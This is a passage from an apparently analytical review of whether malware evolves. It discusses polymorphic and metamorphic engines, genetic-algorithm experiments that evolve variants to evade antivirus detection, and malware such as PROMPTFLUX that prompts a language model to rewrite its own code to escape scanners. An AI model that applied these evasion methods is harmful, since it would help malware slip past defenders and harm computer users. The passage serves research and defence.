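The first starts from Dzt, whose two macros could each spread without the other. He supposed that many people used an antivirus program that detected only one of them. Dzt would begin to die out. If an accident then destroyed the detectable macro on some machine, the other would spread undetected and do better than the complete virus until the vendor added detection for it.

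Bontchev found a real example of the splitting in Dzt.B, the version with one macro. The rest of Chess's scenario, including the scanner, the decline and the takeover, was hypothetical. In the case Bontchev documented, a scanner produced the smaller virus, so it acted as a source of variation rather than selection.

The argument is sound, but selection has little time to act before the vendor updates the scanner. Suppose the scanner reduces the number of complete copies by 20 per cent a week, while the number of undetected halves grows by 60 per cent a week. If there are 1,000 complete copies and one half at the start, the two numbers are roughly equal after ten weeks, at about 110 each. If the vendor updates the scanner after four weeks, there are still about 410 complete copies and only about seven halves. An analyst looking back would probably see a rare variant and have no reason to suspect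 that selection had been favouring it.

Chess also mentions that each Dzt macro carried the other along if it was present. A half that reached a machine with the complete virus could therefore pick up the detectable macro again, which would have reduced the half's advantage while the complete virus was still common.

Chess's second example is entirely hypothetical. He imagined a virus that spreads through an AutoOpen macro and has an AutoClose macro that displays a silly message whenever someone closes a document in March. People who saw the message would install antivirus software, and the virus would suffer "a drastic die-off". But if someone with the virus installed an ordinary macro package in February, and that package had its own AutoClose macro, the harmless macro would overwrite the virus's. AutoOpen copies macros by name, so it would then spread the harmless macro with the virus.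 The new strain would never show the message, so it should outlast the original. He called this "Classic evolution".

Each step resembles something that did happen, since viruses often snatched macros in this way. But the silent strain may benefit little. Software that people installed because of the message would probably remove both strains, since they share the same AutoOpen macro. The silent strain would gain only on machines whose owners had never seen the message and so had no reason to look for a virus.

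Frodo and several variants of Wazzu lost their payloads, but nobody seems to have compared their spread with that of an intact version, so any selective advantage from the loss is untested even in the best real parallels.

Chess drew only modest conclusions from both arguments. He expected people to keep writing the most significant new viruses deliberately, and thought accidental change would mainly increase the number of macro viruses to deal with.

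### Malware families as species

Some researchers hold that malware evolves, and they have built family trees of it. In the largest effort, *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) arranged 103,883 malicious programs from 538 families. They wrote that the principles of mutation, selection and inheritance that govern biological viruses also shape malware "through code reuse and modular propagation".

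The researchers ran each program in an isolated virtual computer, recorded its behaviour and the contents of its memory, and reduced the result to a list of 1,000 numbers. They used the distance between two lists to measure how far the programs had diverged, and built a tree from these distances with standard methods from biology. To check the tree, they predicted that, in each pair of programs sharing an immediate ancestor, the one on the shorter branch had appeared first. They compared this order with the dates on which people first submitted the programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and made a similar comparison between whole families. The agreement was 87 per cent, while guessing would presumably give about 50 per cent.

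Amalan and colleagues' results are good evidence that later malware derives from earlier malware. They are weaker evidence about the families themselves, because the program that compresses the data was trained to recognise antivirus companies' family labels, which pulls programs with the same label together. The results also don't show whether people made the changes, because an author who rewrote part of a worm every month would leave much the same tree as a worm that accumulated accidental changes at the same rate. Amalan and colleagues report that some families "mutate" over ten times faster than others, but this could just mean that some authors release more versions. One lineage they recovered, Mirai's, grew because people edited leaked source code.

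The definition of a malware family supports the same conclusion. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis (2026)* describes a family as a set of variants from a common code base or builder, a tool that assembles malware to order. On this definition, human authorship makes the variants a family.

Family trees can still reveal inheritance that nobody planned. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) traced reused code through the source code of 6,032 Windows malware projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched the 20 projects that had reused the most code from the email worm Mydoom for two kinds of programming mistake. Both kinds turned up in 10 of the 20, compared with 137 (6 per cent) of all 2,259 projects written in C or C++. People probably copied Mydoom's useful functions and got its mistakes with them.

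The mistakes in the code were accidental and the copies inherited them, but programmers did the copying, and there is no sign that the mistakes helped the code spread. Biologists would call this hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it sits next to something that selection favours.

Smith borrowed from ecology instead. In his account, malware has gone through a succession, the process by which one community of species replaces another after a disturbance. He sorted 8,530 families and major variants from 1986 to 2013 into viruses, macro viruses, worms and Trojans, and measured their diversity with the formula

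N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is each type's share of the new threats in a quarter. N is 4 if all four types are equally common and 1 if only one is left. It peaked between 2000 and 2002 and then declined, as Microsoft made Word ask before running macros, floppy disks disappeared and vendors patched the flaws that worms had used.

Succession does not require evolution, though. Smith's own example is the vegetation of Bikini Atoll after the nuclear tests, where shrubs returned within two years, mostly from seeds and old stumps. The mix of species changed without any species having to evolve. The most common malware in his data was Trojans, which accounted for 87 per cent of infections in 2013 and do not copy themselves. Natural selection among replicators therefore cannot explain their success. More likely, criminals found them useful.

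Vlachos and colleagues made the most explicitly Darwinian claim, that the small share of viruses able to "mutate and adapt" caused most security incidents. However, they counted WildList entries as incidents, and every named variant got its own entry. A family whose author released 20 versions would therefore score higher than a family with one version, however many machines each infected. They acknowledged that a worm with one entry might have infected more computers than all the variants of another family.

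### Choosing among designs

Virus writers and antivirus companies put pressure on each other. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) calls the antivirus response to self-disguising viruses "an equally creative solution". This creativity is the main difference from natural selection, which can only build on versions that copied themselves successfully. A worm's author can take it apart, leave it broken for a month, add code from an unrelated program and release it when it works, so the lineage can skip intermediate versions that would not have survived.

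People also select variants for reasons other than how many copies they make. CodeRedII's programmer made it shut down on 1 October, a trait that undirected selection would be expected to remove. Some variants were never selected by how well they spread. Virus Bulletin reported on a collection of 250 slightly altered viruses sent to antivirus researchers. Somebody had apparently changed each one to get past a single product, McAfee's Scan, and many other scanners still detected them. Their author decided whether they had succeeded, and they could have done so without infecting anyone.

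Automation makes the line less clear. Iliopoulos and colleagues note that the attackers behind the Storm Worm sent out thousands of differently wrapped programs and regularly changed features that scanners might recognise. Suppose a malware author's software produces 1,000 builds at random and ten happen to escape detection. If the author tests them all and releases only those ten, the author has selected among variants that nobody designed individually. If the author releases all 1,000 without testing, scanners remove most of them and ten go on spreading without anyone having chosen them. If those ten copy themselves and their copies keep the same wrapping, the process fully meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions for natural selection.

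This example would still fall short of wild evolution, because someone built the tool that produced the variation, and the wrapping changed only the program's appearance. If the tool wrapped each copy afresh, the copies would not inherit the change that had saved their parent. But the example shows that undirected selection on malware requires no unusual conditions, and it has probably happened many times without anyone recording it. Malware lacks a supply of accidental changes that are useful, inherited and frequent enough to accumulate.

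The evidence therefore goes beyond unforeseen behaviour to accidental variants, and perhaps slightly further with the corrupted CIH. None of these cases is evidence of emergent replicators, and no known lineage outside the laboratory has accumulated two useful accidental changes.

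## Polymorphic and metamorphic malware as designed variation

Accidents very rarely altered compiled viruses. From 1990, some virus writers built programs that changed with every copy, and these produced far more different-looking copies than accidents did. These viruses did not evolve, because their writers had decided in advance what could change, and the changes did not affect what the viruses did.

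According to Hamlen's *Stealthy Software*, virus writers stopped making identical copies because the first antivirus scanners relied on fixed sequences of bytes. Bontchev and Tocheva's *Macro and script virus polymorphism* gives the same motive for macro viruses.

### How a virus changes its appearance

An encrypted virus keeps most of its code scrambled and carries a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles that code when the program runs. If each copy uses a new key, the scrambled part looks different in each one. But the decryptor must stay unscrambled because the computer runs it first, so a scanner can still look for the decryptor.

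A polymorphic engine is code that an author writes to change a virus's appearance with each copy while keeping its function the same. It gives each copy a new key and a new decryptor, which it can vary by adding instructions that do nothing. Mark Washburn's virus 1260 varied its decryptor this way in 1990. Some simpler viruses assembled their decryptors from short lists of interchangeable parts, which gave perhaps a few hundred combinations, few enough for an antivirus vendor to deal with one by one.

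Hamlen dates the first dedicated engines to 1991 and gives the Mutation Engine, or MtE, as an example. Its author, a Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger, made it a separate module that other people could attach to their own viruses, so someone who could not write polymorphic code could still make a polymorphic virus. But antivirus companies that had a method for recognising the module's decryptors could find any virus that used it, even one that nobody had seen before.

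Vendors also built scanners that run a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, wait for its decryptor to finish, and search the result. Every copy of the virus decrypts to the same body, so a single byte sequence is again enough to detect it.

A metamorphic engine, which the virus's author writes, removes that constant body by rewriting the whole virus into an equivalent form at each copy, much as 12 can be written as 2 × 6 or 15 − 3. Simile, released in March 2002 by a writer calling himself the Mental Driller, worked this way. Metamorphic viruses often translate their own machine code into a simpler intermediate form, edit that, and translate it back. The engine is part of the virus, so it rewrites itself too. Zmist, from about a year earlier than Simile, also took apart the program it was infecting, spread its own code among that program's instructions and rebuilt the file, which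 left no single block of viral code to find.

### A million forms of one virus

Even a simple trick can give a virus a very large number of forms. *Are There Any Polymorphic Macro Viruses at All?* (Szappanos, 2002) describes a Word virus called Nasty that, among other things, shuffled the order in which its commands listed their settings. A command with three settings can list them in 3! = 6 ways, and Word does the same thing in every case. A virus with eight such commands would have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 forms.

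Suppose a million copies of such a virus are in circulation, no two alike, and each makes 1.2 successful copies on average. If form *i* has a share pᵢ of the population and fitness wᵢ, its expected share in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ wᵢ / w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Here every wᵢ is 1.2, so w̄ is 1.2 as well and pᵢ′ = pᵢ. Chance may make some forms commoner than others, but selection has nothing to act on, however many forms there are.

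Now suppose a vendor finds a way to recognise what the virus does, such as copying itself into Word's global template, and blocks 95 per cent of attempts. The fitness of every form falls to 0.06 at once. The million copies leave 60,000 after one round, then 3,600, 216 and 13, and probably none after the fifth. If one of the original million had behaved in a way the detector missed, its line would have kept its fitness of 1.2 and, on average, outnumbered all the others by the fifth round.

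Iliopoulos and colleagues made this argument in general terms. They contrasted cryptic variation with functional variation, which changes what a program does, and argued that a behavioural signature would detect all the cryptic variants equally well and could drive the population to extinction. The argument holds if the detector can observe the behaviour, but some engines interfered with that. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a virus called Drill that made random calls to system functions to confuse the simulated computers that scanners used. Some of its copies may therefore have been harder to analyse than others, and so slightly fitter, although the functions came from a predefined set.

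### Limits that the author set

Szappanos measured how well macro viruses disguised themselves, using a tool that scores the similarity of two macro programs by how often short fragments of instructions occur in each. A score of 1 is a perfect match. His examples show what each virus writer had allowed to vary.

| Virus | What differed between copies | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw | the macro's name | all the code |
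| Class family | comments on every other line, often with the user's name, the date or the printer | the instructions |
| IIS.I | the names of variables | the instructions (a score above 0.999) |
| Slow | the key, and the names of variables | the decoded program, apart from those names |
| Polymac.A | the names of variables, and blocks of junk code | the few lines that did the work |

How much a virus's appearance varies between copies depends on what the scanner examines. Outlaw counted as polymorphic only because some early scanners looked for macros by name. Copies of IIS.I differed greatly in their source text, but the instructions Word compiled from that text were almost identical.

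Polymac was the best disguised of the five. Three samples had similarity scores below 0.8 against one another, while unrelated viruses scored around 0.6. Szappanos thought even this resemblance came mostly from the junk, because the engine built the junk from a limited set of constructions. Removing the junk from one excerpt left only a line that saved the document and a line that closed it. His general remedy, which scanners already used for simpler cases, was to strip out comments, blank lines and junk, and replace the variable names with standard labels, so that copies of a virus become identical again.

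Some limits on variation came from mistakes. IIS.I's author meant it to rename every variable but forgot some. Slow scrambled its text by shifting each character a fixed number of places, between 4 and 14, so it had only 11 possible keys. Copying could not have added another, because nothing in the virus could alter the rule that chose the key.

Hamlen makes the same point about compiled malware. Its mutations come from a finite set of rules and take no account of how scanners recognise the program. Defenders build a signature from whatever all the copies share, and it works until somebody changes the malware more radically, usually by hand. Hamlen and his colleagues built a laboratory program, Frankenstein, that is not limited to a finite set of rules because it reassembles itself from fragments of ordinary software it finds on the machine. Its copies still do the same thing, and Hamlen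 acknowledges that this method does not defeat detectors that examine what a program would do.

### Whether scanners selected among the forms

Scanners could select among the forms that an engine makes, as they could among randomly wrapped programs that an author releases untested, but only if copies inherit their form. Suppose an engine makes two kinds of decryptor and a popular scanner recognises only one, so copies with that kind leave half as many offspring. If the engine picks the kind afresh for each copy, with equal odds, half of every new generation will still be recognisable.

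The result is different if a copy normally keeps its parent's decryptor and picks afresh only once in a hundred times. If p is the share of copies with the unrecognised kind, the share in the next generation is

p′ = 0.99 × 2p/(1 + p) + 0.005.

The fraction is the share after scanning, and the other numbers account for the occasional new pick. If p starts at 50 per cent, it reaches 96 per cent after five rounds of copying and levels off at about 99 per cent. This is natural selection but, as with the wrapped programs, not wild evolution. The virus can only end up with a decryptor that its engine could make from the start.

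Some virus writers did build viruses that mutated slowly, but for another reason. Antivirus researchers study a polymorphic virus by letting it infect a large number of bait files and comparing the results. If it seldom changes, all the bait files come out alike, and the vendor may end up with detection that misses other forms. Inherited appearance was a side effect of this trick. (The Word virus Slow was not an example, despite its name, since it chose a new key and new variable names each time it infected a document.)

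Zevota, a macro virus that Szappanos describes, mutated when it sent itself by email but not when it infected documents on the same machine. Copies that spread when people shared those documents therefore inherited its appearance. A form that scanners missed could have spread more widely through an office than forms they caught. FutureNot, another of his examples, added a comment to itself on each new machine, so the number of comments was the number of computers infected along that chain. Copies inherited these comments and accumulated more, as with Gambler.A's blank lines, but here the author had intended it.

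No published work seems to have shown that scanners shifted a virus population towards the forms they missed. This absence is weak evidence that it never happened, because antivirus companies wanted detection that covered every form and had little reason to collect the dated samples needed to test for such a shift.

Selection on appearance also requires a scanner that can already recognize the malware family. Hamlen notes that Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and its relatives had little or no polymorphism. One of these relatives, Flame, was very large at 20 megabytes and went undiscovered for more than two years.

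### Malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

A language model could remove the limit that the author's rules impose, since it can rewrite a program in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first malware the group had seen that called a language model while running. One family, PROMPTFLUX, comes closest to a metamorphic virus that uses a model to rewrite itself. Google's analysts identified it in early June 2025. It is a Windows script that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus products will not recognise it. It also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

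Google's analysts found no sign that PROMPTFLUX had worked on anyone. They concluded that it was still in development or testing and could not, as it stood, compromise a victim's device or network. In one version, the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the script with its new form, although the program still requested new code and logged the responses. Another version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the entire script while keeping the decoy program, the access key and the rewriting instructions intact.

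A person also selected among the versions. *AI-powered malware is here* (Axios, 2025) reports that the malware's author kept uploading updated versions to VirusTotal, probably to see how well they evaded detection. Google's team had found the malware by searching VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. Every version had to do that, so searching for this behaviour caught copies whose text differed. The built-in access key was another shared weakness, because Google could disable it.

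The hourly version is still a new kind of design, because an ordinary engine follows rules that preserve the program's function, whereas this version depends on a model following a prompt to do so. If the model made an error or left something out, the next rewrite would start from the altered script and inherit the change. Such accidental variants could differ in what they did, and a lineage of them could meet every condition for natural selection on function.

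At first, rewriting would most likely reduce the number of working copies. If each hourly rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the script, and each machine kept only the latest version, 79 per cent of infected machines would still have a working copy after a day and only 18 per cent after a week. A script that had accidentally lost its rewriting instructions but could still copy itself would outlast the others wherever scanners were not looking for it, so selection could well favour versions that stopped changing.

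Russian government hackers used one of the families that Google described, PROMPTSTEAL, in a live operation against Ukrainian targets. The program, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, queried a language model for commands to collect system information and documents, and ran whatever the model returned. The wording of the commands could vary between runs, but Google does not report that the program rewrote or copied itself, so there was nothing for a later generation to inherit.

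The press and outside specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. The headline of Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) is overstated, since Google listed three of the five families as seen in operations. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told Assured Intelligence (2025) that the discoveries were the first evidence of AI working inside an attack, while Tony Gee, a consultant, called them "pretty minor". They were minor as evidence about self-changing malware, because the one family meant to rewrite itself was unfinished.

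Later programs moved away from self-rewriting. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, which does not update itself but requests code from Gemini to download and run more malware. The samples differed in small increments and came from a single VirusTotal account, so one person or a small group was probably testing them. Google's group had still seen no AI technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

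The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of filler code written by a language model. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, and comments in CANFAIL identify blocks that do nothing, which suggests that the author asked for them. Junk code is an old technique, but here the model apparently supplied it while the author was writing the program, rather than at each copy.

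Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that has four commercial language models vote on what it does next. Cisco Talos, a security company's research arm, reported it in September 2026. Unlike an engine that changes only a program's appearance, the voting changes the program's behaviour from one machine to another. But the models choose from a fixed menu of stealing data, injecting code or making sure the program survives a restart, so the malware's developer again set the limits. The researchers confirmed from the code that the voting should work, but their copy had placeholder access keys and they never saw it run against a real target.

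## Genetic algorithms that evolve malware in the laboratory

Polymorphic engine writers decided in advance what forms their viruses could take. Some researchers, and at least two virus writers, have instead used genetic algorithms, a search method modeled on natural selection. The programmer specifies what may change and how to score the result, and a computer tries combinations until one scores well. If malware can evolve at all, its evolution should be easiest to observe under these conditions.

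### How the search works

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of program versions, usually altered copies of known malware. A computer scores each version, for instance by the share of antivirus products that fail to recognise it, and versions with better scores are more likely to become parents. New versions come from randomly changing one parent or combining parts of two. The researchers, or software they have written, check that the new versions still work. The new versions then replace some or all of the old ones, and the process repeats.

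This process meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions for evolution, but the researchers' software makes the offspring, so a version with a good score gets them even if it couldn't infect anything. In the wild, a worm leaves descendants only by copying itself, and nobody inspects the copies.

### Viruses that carried a search with them

Virus writers tried something like this before researchers did. Simile, a metamorphic virus from 2002, had traits that its author fully programmed and then weighted to make some more likely than others. Ferrie called this "a kind of evolution" but pointed out that it cannot produce new behaviours. Changing the weights only changes how often each existing trait appears.

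Peter Ferrie and Heather Shannon of Symantec analysed the email worm W32/Zellome in Virus Bulletin in May 2005 and thought it existed only to demonstrate its polymorphic engine. The engine encrypted the worm by replacing each byte with a number calculated from a randomly chosen quadratic function. It then used a genetic algorithm to find a formula that the new version could use to turn those numbers back into bytes. The algorithm generated 16,384 random arithmetic expressions, scored each by how close its results came to the original bytes, and then mutated and combined the better ones until one worked for all 256 possible bytes.

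The search usually took 50 to 150 generations, or about 0.8 to 2.5 million expressions (many of them duplicates), to find one decryptor. It could take from five minutes to half a day. The quadratic formula from school algebra would have given the answer at once, because it reverses any quadratic function. The search did find part of that formula. Every decryptor that Ferrie and Shannon saw contained a square root, while only a quarter contained a sine, although the malware's author had made both available.

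Selection in Zellome acted on formulas within one computer, and a formula's score did not depend on whether a copy of the worm survived. Each search started again from random expressions, so improvements could not build up from machine to machine. The two analysts concluded that the output was essentially the same as an ordinary polymorphic engine's and no harder to detect. Zellome also had bugs. Its first two variants lacked a file they needed to build new versions, so building failed on any machine that did not already have it.

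Iliopoulos and colleagues cite Zellome as an example of "failed implementation attempts" at self-evolving malware. They do not explain why, but the judgment follows from their distinction between cryptic and functional variation, since every Zellome decryptor unpacked the same worm. By that standard, Zellome would have failed even without its bugs. Simile fails in the same way, whereas the later virus Flibi at least exposed its own instructions to mutation.

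### Reassembling Bagle

In *Evolvable Malware* (2009), Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues described their work as the first empirical work on evolving computer viruses. They obtained 15 of the many variants of Bagle, an email worm from 2004, and represented each by 14 features, such as the date it stopped working and the subject line of its emails. Each member of their population was a list of values for these features, drawn from a library covering the Bagle family.

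The score measured how closely a version resembled a known variant. If fᵢ is the resemblance for feature i, from 0 for no match to 1 for an exact one, the score is the average

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₄) / 14.

The researchers used some of the known variants to guide the search and held back the others as a test. After 500 generations, the average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 against the five guiding variants they report, and from 0.42 to 0.61 against five of the test variants. In their largest population, about half the versions matched test variants. They argued that this amounted to evolution, because the search started from a random population and they had not used the test variants to guide it.

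The library weakens this argument because it held all the values that Bagle variants could use, presumably including those of the test variants, so the search only had to combine known parts. With just five values for each of the 14 features, there would be 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, possible lists. But nearly all of these would be Bagle with different settings, although a few might combine abilities that no earlier variant had together. The score also pulled the population towards variants that people had already written.

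On a real network, the fitter worm is the one that makes more copies. Noreen and colleagues wrote that the traditional idea of fitness does not apply to malware, because there is no such thing as the fittest malware. That is reasonable for their experiment, in which nothing spread, but wrong for worms that do spread.

The researchers built files from a sample of the evolved versions and tested them with two antivirus products. AVG detected 98.98 per cent of the versions that came from the guiding variants. Symantec's product identified 26.64 per cent of the files it scanned as Bagle and 14.46 per cent as Sality, which was in neither group of variants, and detected nothing in the other 58.9 per cent. Noreen and colleagues took these results as proof that they had evolved unseen malware, but a scanner can miss a file either because it is a new working variant or because it is broken. The researchers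 acknowledged that only running an unknown version could establish that it was malware, and they limited the study to known variants instead. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a search can reassemble known worms from their parts, but it provides almost no evidence that a search can find new ones.

### Scores from antivirus products

Babaagba, Tan and Hart, of Edinburgh Napier University, took more care to check that their versions worked. In *Nowhere Metamorphic Malware Can Hide*, they set out to produce likely future variants of Android malware so that defenders could train detectors on them. They criticised an earlier Android study for scoring each version by how many of eight antivirus products it evaded, because a whole number from 0 to 8 gave the search little guidance and it was unclear whether the successful versions were still malicious.

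The Napier score combined three fractions: the share of 63 antivirus engines on VirusTotal that recognised the version, the similarity of its code to the original's, and the similarity of its behaviour. Lower was better. The original malware, which 37 engines detected, scored

(0.597 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.866.

A version that did not run received a score of 1, the worst possible. The researchers also used an analysis tool to check that the evolved versions were still malicious, and discarded the results for any that were not.

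Each run tried only about 120 versions. When the score was the detection rate alone, the best version in each of ten runs had a rate below 0.32, and the lowest was 0.278, so even a very short search could cut detection by about half. Of the 37 engines that detected the original, 17 missed the best version in all ten runs and 14 caught it in all ten. If the search had been finding subtle weaknesses, the results would probably have varied more from run to run. It seems more likely that the 17 engines depended on details of the file that almost any change would disturb, much as an accident could hide CIH from scanners.

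The behavioural results are harder to interpret. Some versions were only 35 per cent similar to the original in behaviour, although the researchers had used only changes that should not affect what a program does. They measured behaviour by counting the program's requests to the operating system while a tool simulated a user. Those counts may differ between runs of the same program, and the researchers seem to have assumed, without checking, that two runs of the original would match perfectly.

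Babaagba and colleagues left the training of detectors to later work. Murali, Thangavel and Velayutham (2023), in *Evolving malware variants as antigens for antivirus systems*, report that the same group then evolved a diverse set of Android variants in 2020 and found them useful for training several machine-learning algorithms.

### Scores for being different

Murali and colleagues had the same purpose but did not trust detection rates as a way to score viruses. In early trials, even the crudest changes got a virus past many scanners, so a search that rewarded evasion kept making those changes. Pressure from scanners therefore does not favor more sophisticated malware where a trivial change is enough to evade them.

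Their system, MAGE, instead rewards versions for being unlike the rest of the population. It measures the similarity of two programs, A and B, with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number of different elements in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two programs with ten distinct lines each, five of them in common, have a similarity of 5/15, or one third.

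The researchers started from Timid, a 264-byte virus whose code appeared in a 1991 book, and compared three ways of scoring the versions they evolved from it. When they rewarded only difference from the original virus, the versions remained about 92 per cent similar on average. When they rewarded difference from the whole population, similarity fell to 27 per cent. The third score added scanner results at intervals and gave 28 per cent, but 500 generations took up to 72 hours, compared with less than 30 minutes for the second score. This was partly because VirusTotal restricts scanning.

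Twenty-nine antivirus engines detected the original Timid, but some evolved versions got past all but one or two. Twenty engines detected Intruder, a more complex virus from the same book, and between zero and four detected its best evolved versions. Murali and colleagues cite the remaining detections of Timid as evidence that every version was still active malware, but this evidence is weak because a scanner may also recognise a broken copy. In their tests, the most dissimilar versions also successfully infected an isolated virtual computer, which is better evidence.

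MAGE had few broken programs to weed out because the researchers allowed only cryptic changes, which alter a virus's code but not its behaviour. They had tried several other kinds of change and rejected them as unsuitable. The longest run produced 34,420 working versions of Timid over 1,721 generations, all of which appeared to behave like the original.

The runs ended when the programs grew so long that the software that built them into runnable files failed, which happened at generation 619 in the shortest run. Length did not affect a program's score, but it might matter a great deal on a real network. Slammer, for example, had to fit into one packet.

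### Attacks on machine-learning classifiers

Many antivirus products now include a classifier, a program trained on large numbers of labelled files to estimate whether a new file is malicious. Classifiers suit genetic algorithms well because they often give a graded score instead of a yes or no, so even slight improvements can be measured.

The main difficulty has been keeping the programs intact. Murali and colleagues report that Castro and others used genetic programming in 2019 to evolve Windows malware that would evade detection, and that 53 per cent of the variants were corrupt, even though the changes came from a prepared list of ways to alter a Windows file. Researchers in a laboratory can discard the corrupt variants and try again. If 53 per cent of a spreading virus's copies were corrupt, each working copy would have to produce on average at least 1/0.47, or about 2.1, new copies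 to keep the number of working copies from falling.

Menéndez and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Murali and colleagues, evolved a packer, a wrapper around a program, to disguise malware from VirusTotal's engines. The engines took about three days to start detecting the new patterns and two days to stop detecting them, which suggests that an old disguise may later work again.

In the more recent *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) is less optimistic about using evolved malware for defence, concluding that a search aimed at fooling a detector cannot guarantee enough varied examples, or even one success. Checking that each variant still works usually means running it in isolation, which is slow. The search also needs a good detector to test variants against, and defenders may not have one when a new malware family has just appeared. Rullo adds that selecting the changes that work best tends to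 reduce variety, which agrees with the early trials of MAGE.

Rullo also cautions that detectors trained on evolved variants may not recognise future ones. Some earlier tests used the same attack method to generate both the training and test examples, so they could not show whether the detector would handle other attacks. He cites a study by Zainab and colleagues, which found that such training helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against other attacks.

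His own method trains a detector on generated lists of numbers, like those the detector uses internally to represent malware, rather than on generated programs. He reports that this improved detection of unseen variants in real malware families. This may well be a better approach for defenders, but these "phantoms" reveal little about evolution because they have no corresponding program that could run or copy itself.

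Language models can also supply the changes. *LLMalMorph* (Akil and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite the source code of existing malware, with people helping to compile and debug the results. It did not use search or target a particular detector. Its measure of preserved function ranged from about 31.5 per cent for a sample called Fungus to 75 per cent for one called HiddenVNC, and some rewrites compiled but did not do what the original did. A model edits code much less blindly than random mutation does, yet it still often broke the program. The study made only one round of changes, without selection, so it shows little about what would happen over many generations.

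### What a wild lineage would have to do without

The four searches described in most detail differ in what the programmers provided.

| Search | Starting population | What the score measured | How versions stayed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zellome | random formulas | closeness to the right bytes | the worm's own code never changed |
| Noreen and colleagues | random lists of known Bagle values | likeness to known variants | the researchers did not verify unknown versions |
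| Babaagba and colleagues | altered copies of one Android program | detection, and similarity to the original | broken versions got the worst score |
| Murali and colleagues | altered copies of an old virus | difference from the rest of the population | the researchers allowed only harmless changes |

The Napier and MAGE results are good evidence that working variants exist close to known malware and that a search can find them quickly. They are much weaker evidence about new abilities. Rullo doubts that methods based on disguise can capture changes in how a program operates, such as when ransomware goes from encrypting files directly to encrypting them from inside another program's process. None of these experiments produced a virus with a new way to spread.

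Malware evolving in the wild would have plenty of copies. MAGE's trials mostly used 20 versions at a time, whereas Slammer infected 75,000 machines. But Slammer's copies were essentially identical, while the researchers' software introduced new variation in every generation.

In the wild, the number of successful copies also serves as a score, and it may be a fairly effective one. Suppose a virus and its variant had the detection rates from the Napier experiment, 0.597 for the original and 0.278 for the variant, and that each engine protected an equal share of machines and blocked every copy it recognised. The variant would then make 0.722/0.403, or about 1.8, times as many successful copies per round. Starting at one in a thousand, it would catch up with the original after about 12 rounds of copying. At one round an hour this would take half a day, so the variant could outnumber the original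 before scanners adapted, if they needed the three days that Menéndez and colleagues observed. At one round a day it probably could not. The scores in the Bagle and MAGE experiments would not help a lineage spread in the wild, though, because resembling an old worm or differing from one's relatives does not in itself produce copies.

A lineage that evolved on its own would have nobody to choose safe changes in advance or replace the versions that break. Accidental damage to a program is not limited to harmless edits. The lack of this help matters more than the lack of a fitness score, because the researchers had to provide the help in some form whenever they wanted working programs.

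A virus could in principle carry its own stock of safe changes and a way to test the results, as Zellome carried its search. Its copies would have to inherit the changes that worked. But like the randomly wrapped programs, such a lineage would not count as having evolved in the wild.

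## Why random changes usually break programs

In the wild, nobody chooses safe changes or replaces broken versions, so a lineage's survival depends on how much its programs can change and still work. Chess thought machine-code viruses could tolerate almost no change and macro viruses a good deal. The prose instructions that people give to language models may tolerate even more.

The usual measure of this tolerance is the neutral fraction, the share of random changes that leave a program able to work and copy itself. A program's evolvability, or how readily random changes produce working and sometimes better versions of it, depends heavily on this fraction because the intermediate versions on the way to a new ability have to survive. Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that evolution works best when 10 to 40 per cent of changes are neutral, which is also roughly the range for proteins. They put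 the neutral fraction for x86, the machine language of ordinary PCs, at "fractions of a percent".

### The arithmetic

Suppose each change has the same chance *f* of being harmless, whatever happened before. The chance that a single line of descent survives *k* changes is then

f^k.

The table uses *f* = 0.005 for x86 code and *f* = 0.3 for an evolvable language.

| Changes in a row | Chance of survival, f = 0.005 | Chance of survival, f = 0.3 |
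|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 30 per cent |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 9 per cent |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 2.7 per cent |
| 5 | 1 in 320 billion | 1 in 410 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 170,000 |

If each of Slammer's 75,000 copies had undergone one random change, about 375 would have survived at the lower rate of 0.5%, and 22,500 at the higher rate of 30%. A second change, with no copying in between, would have left about two survivors at the lower rate and 6,750 at the higher.

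A spreading worm does better than this because its working copies multiply. If every new copy contained exactly one change, each working copy would have to make 200 others to keep the worm's numbers steady at a neutral fraction of *f* = 0.005, or three or four at *f* = 0.3. But copies of real malware hardly ever change, and the unchanged ones keep the lineage going. The neutral fraction then determines how often a working variant appears.

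At the average memory-error rate measured in Barcelona, a worm that infected a million machines would produce about 0.5 altered copies. One such outbreak in 400 would yield a working variant at the lower value for the share of changes a program survives, and one in seven at the higher value. A shortage of accidental changes would therefore limit evolution even in a worm that tolerated them well.

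### Where the low figure came from

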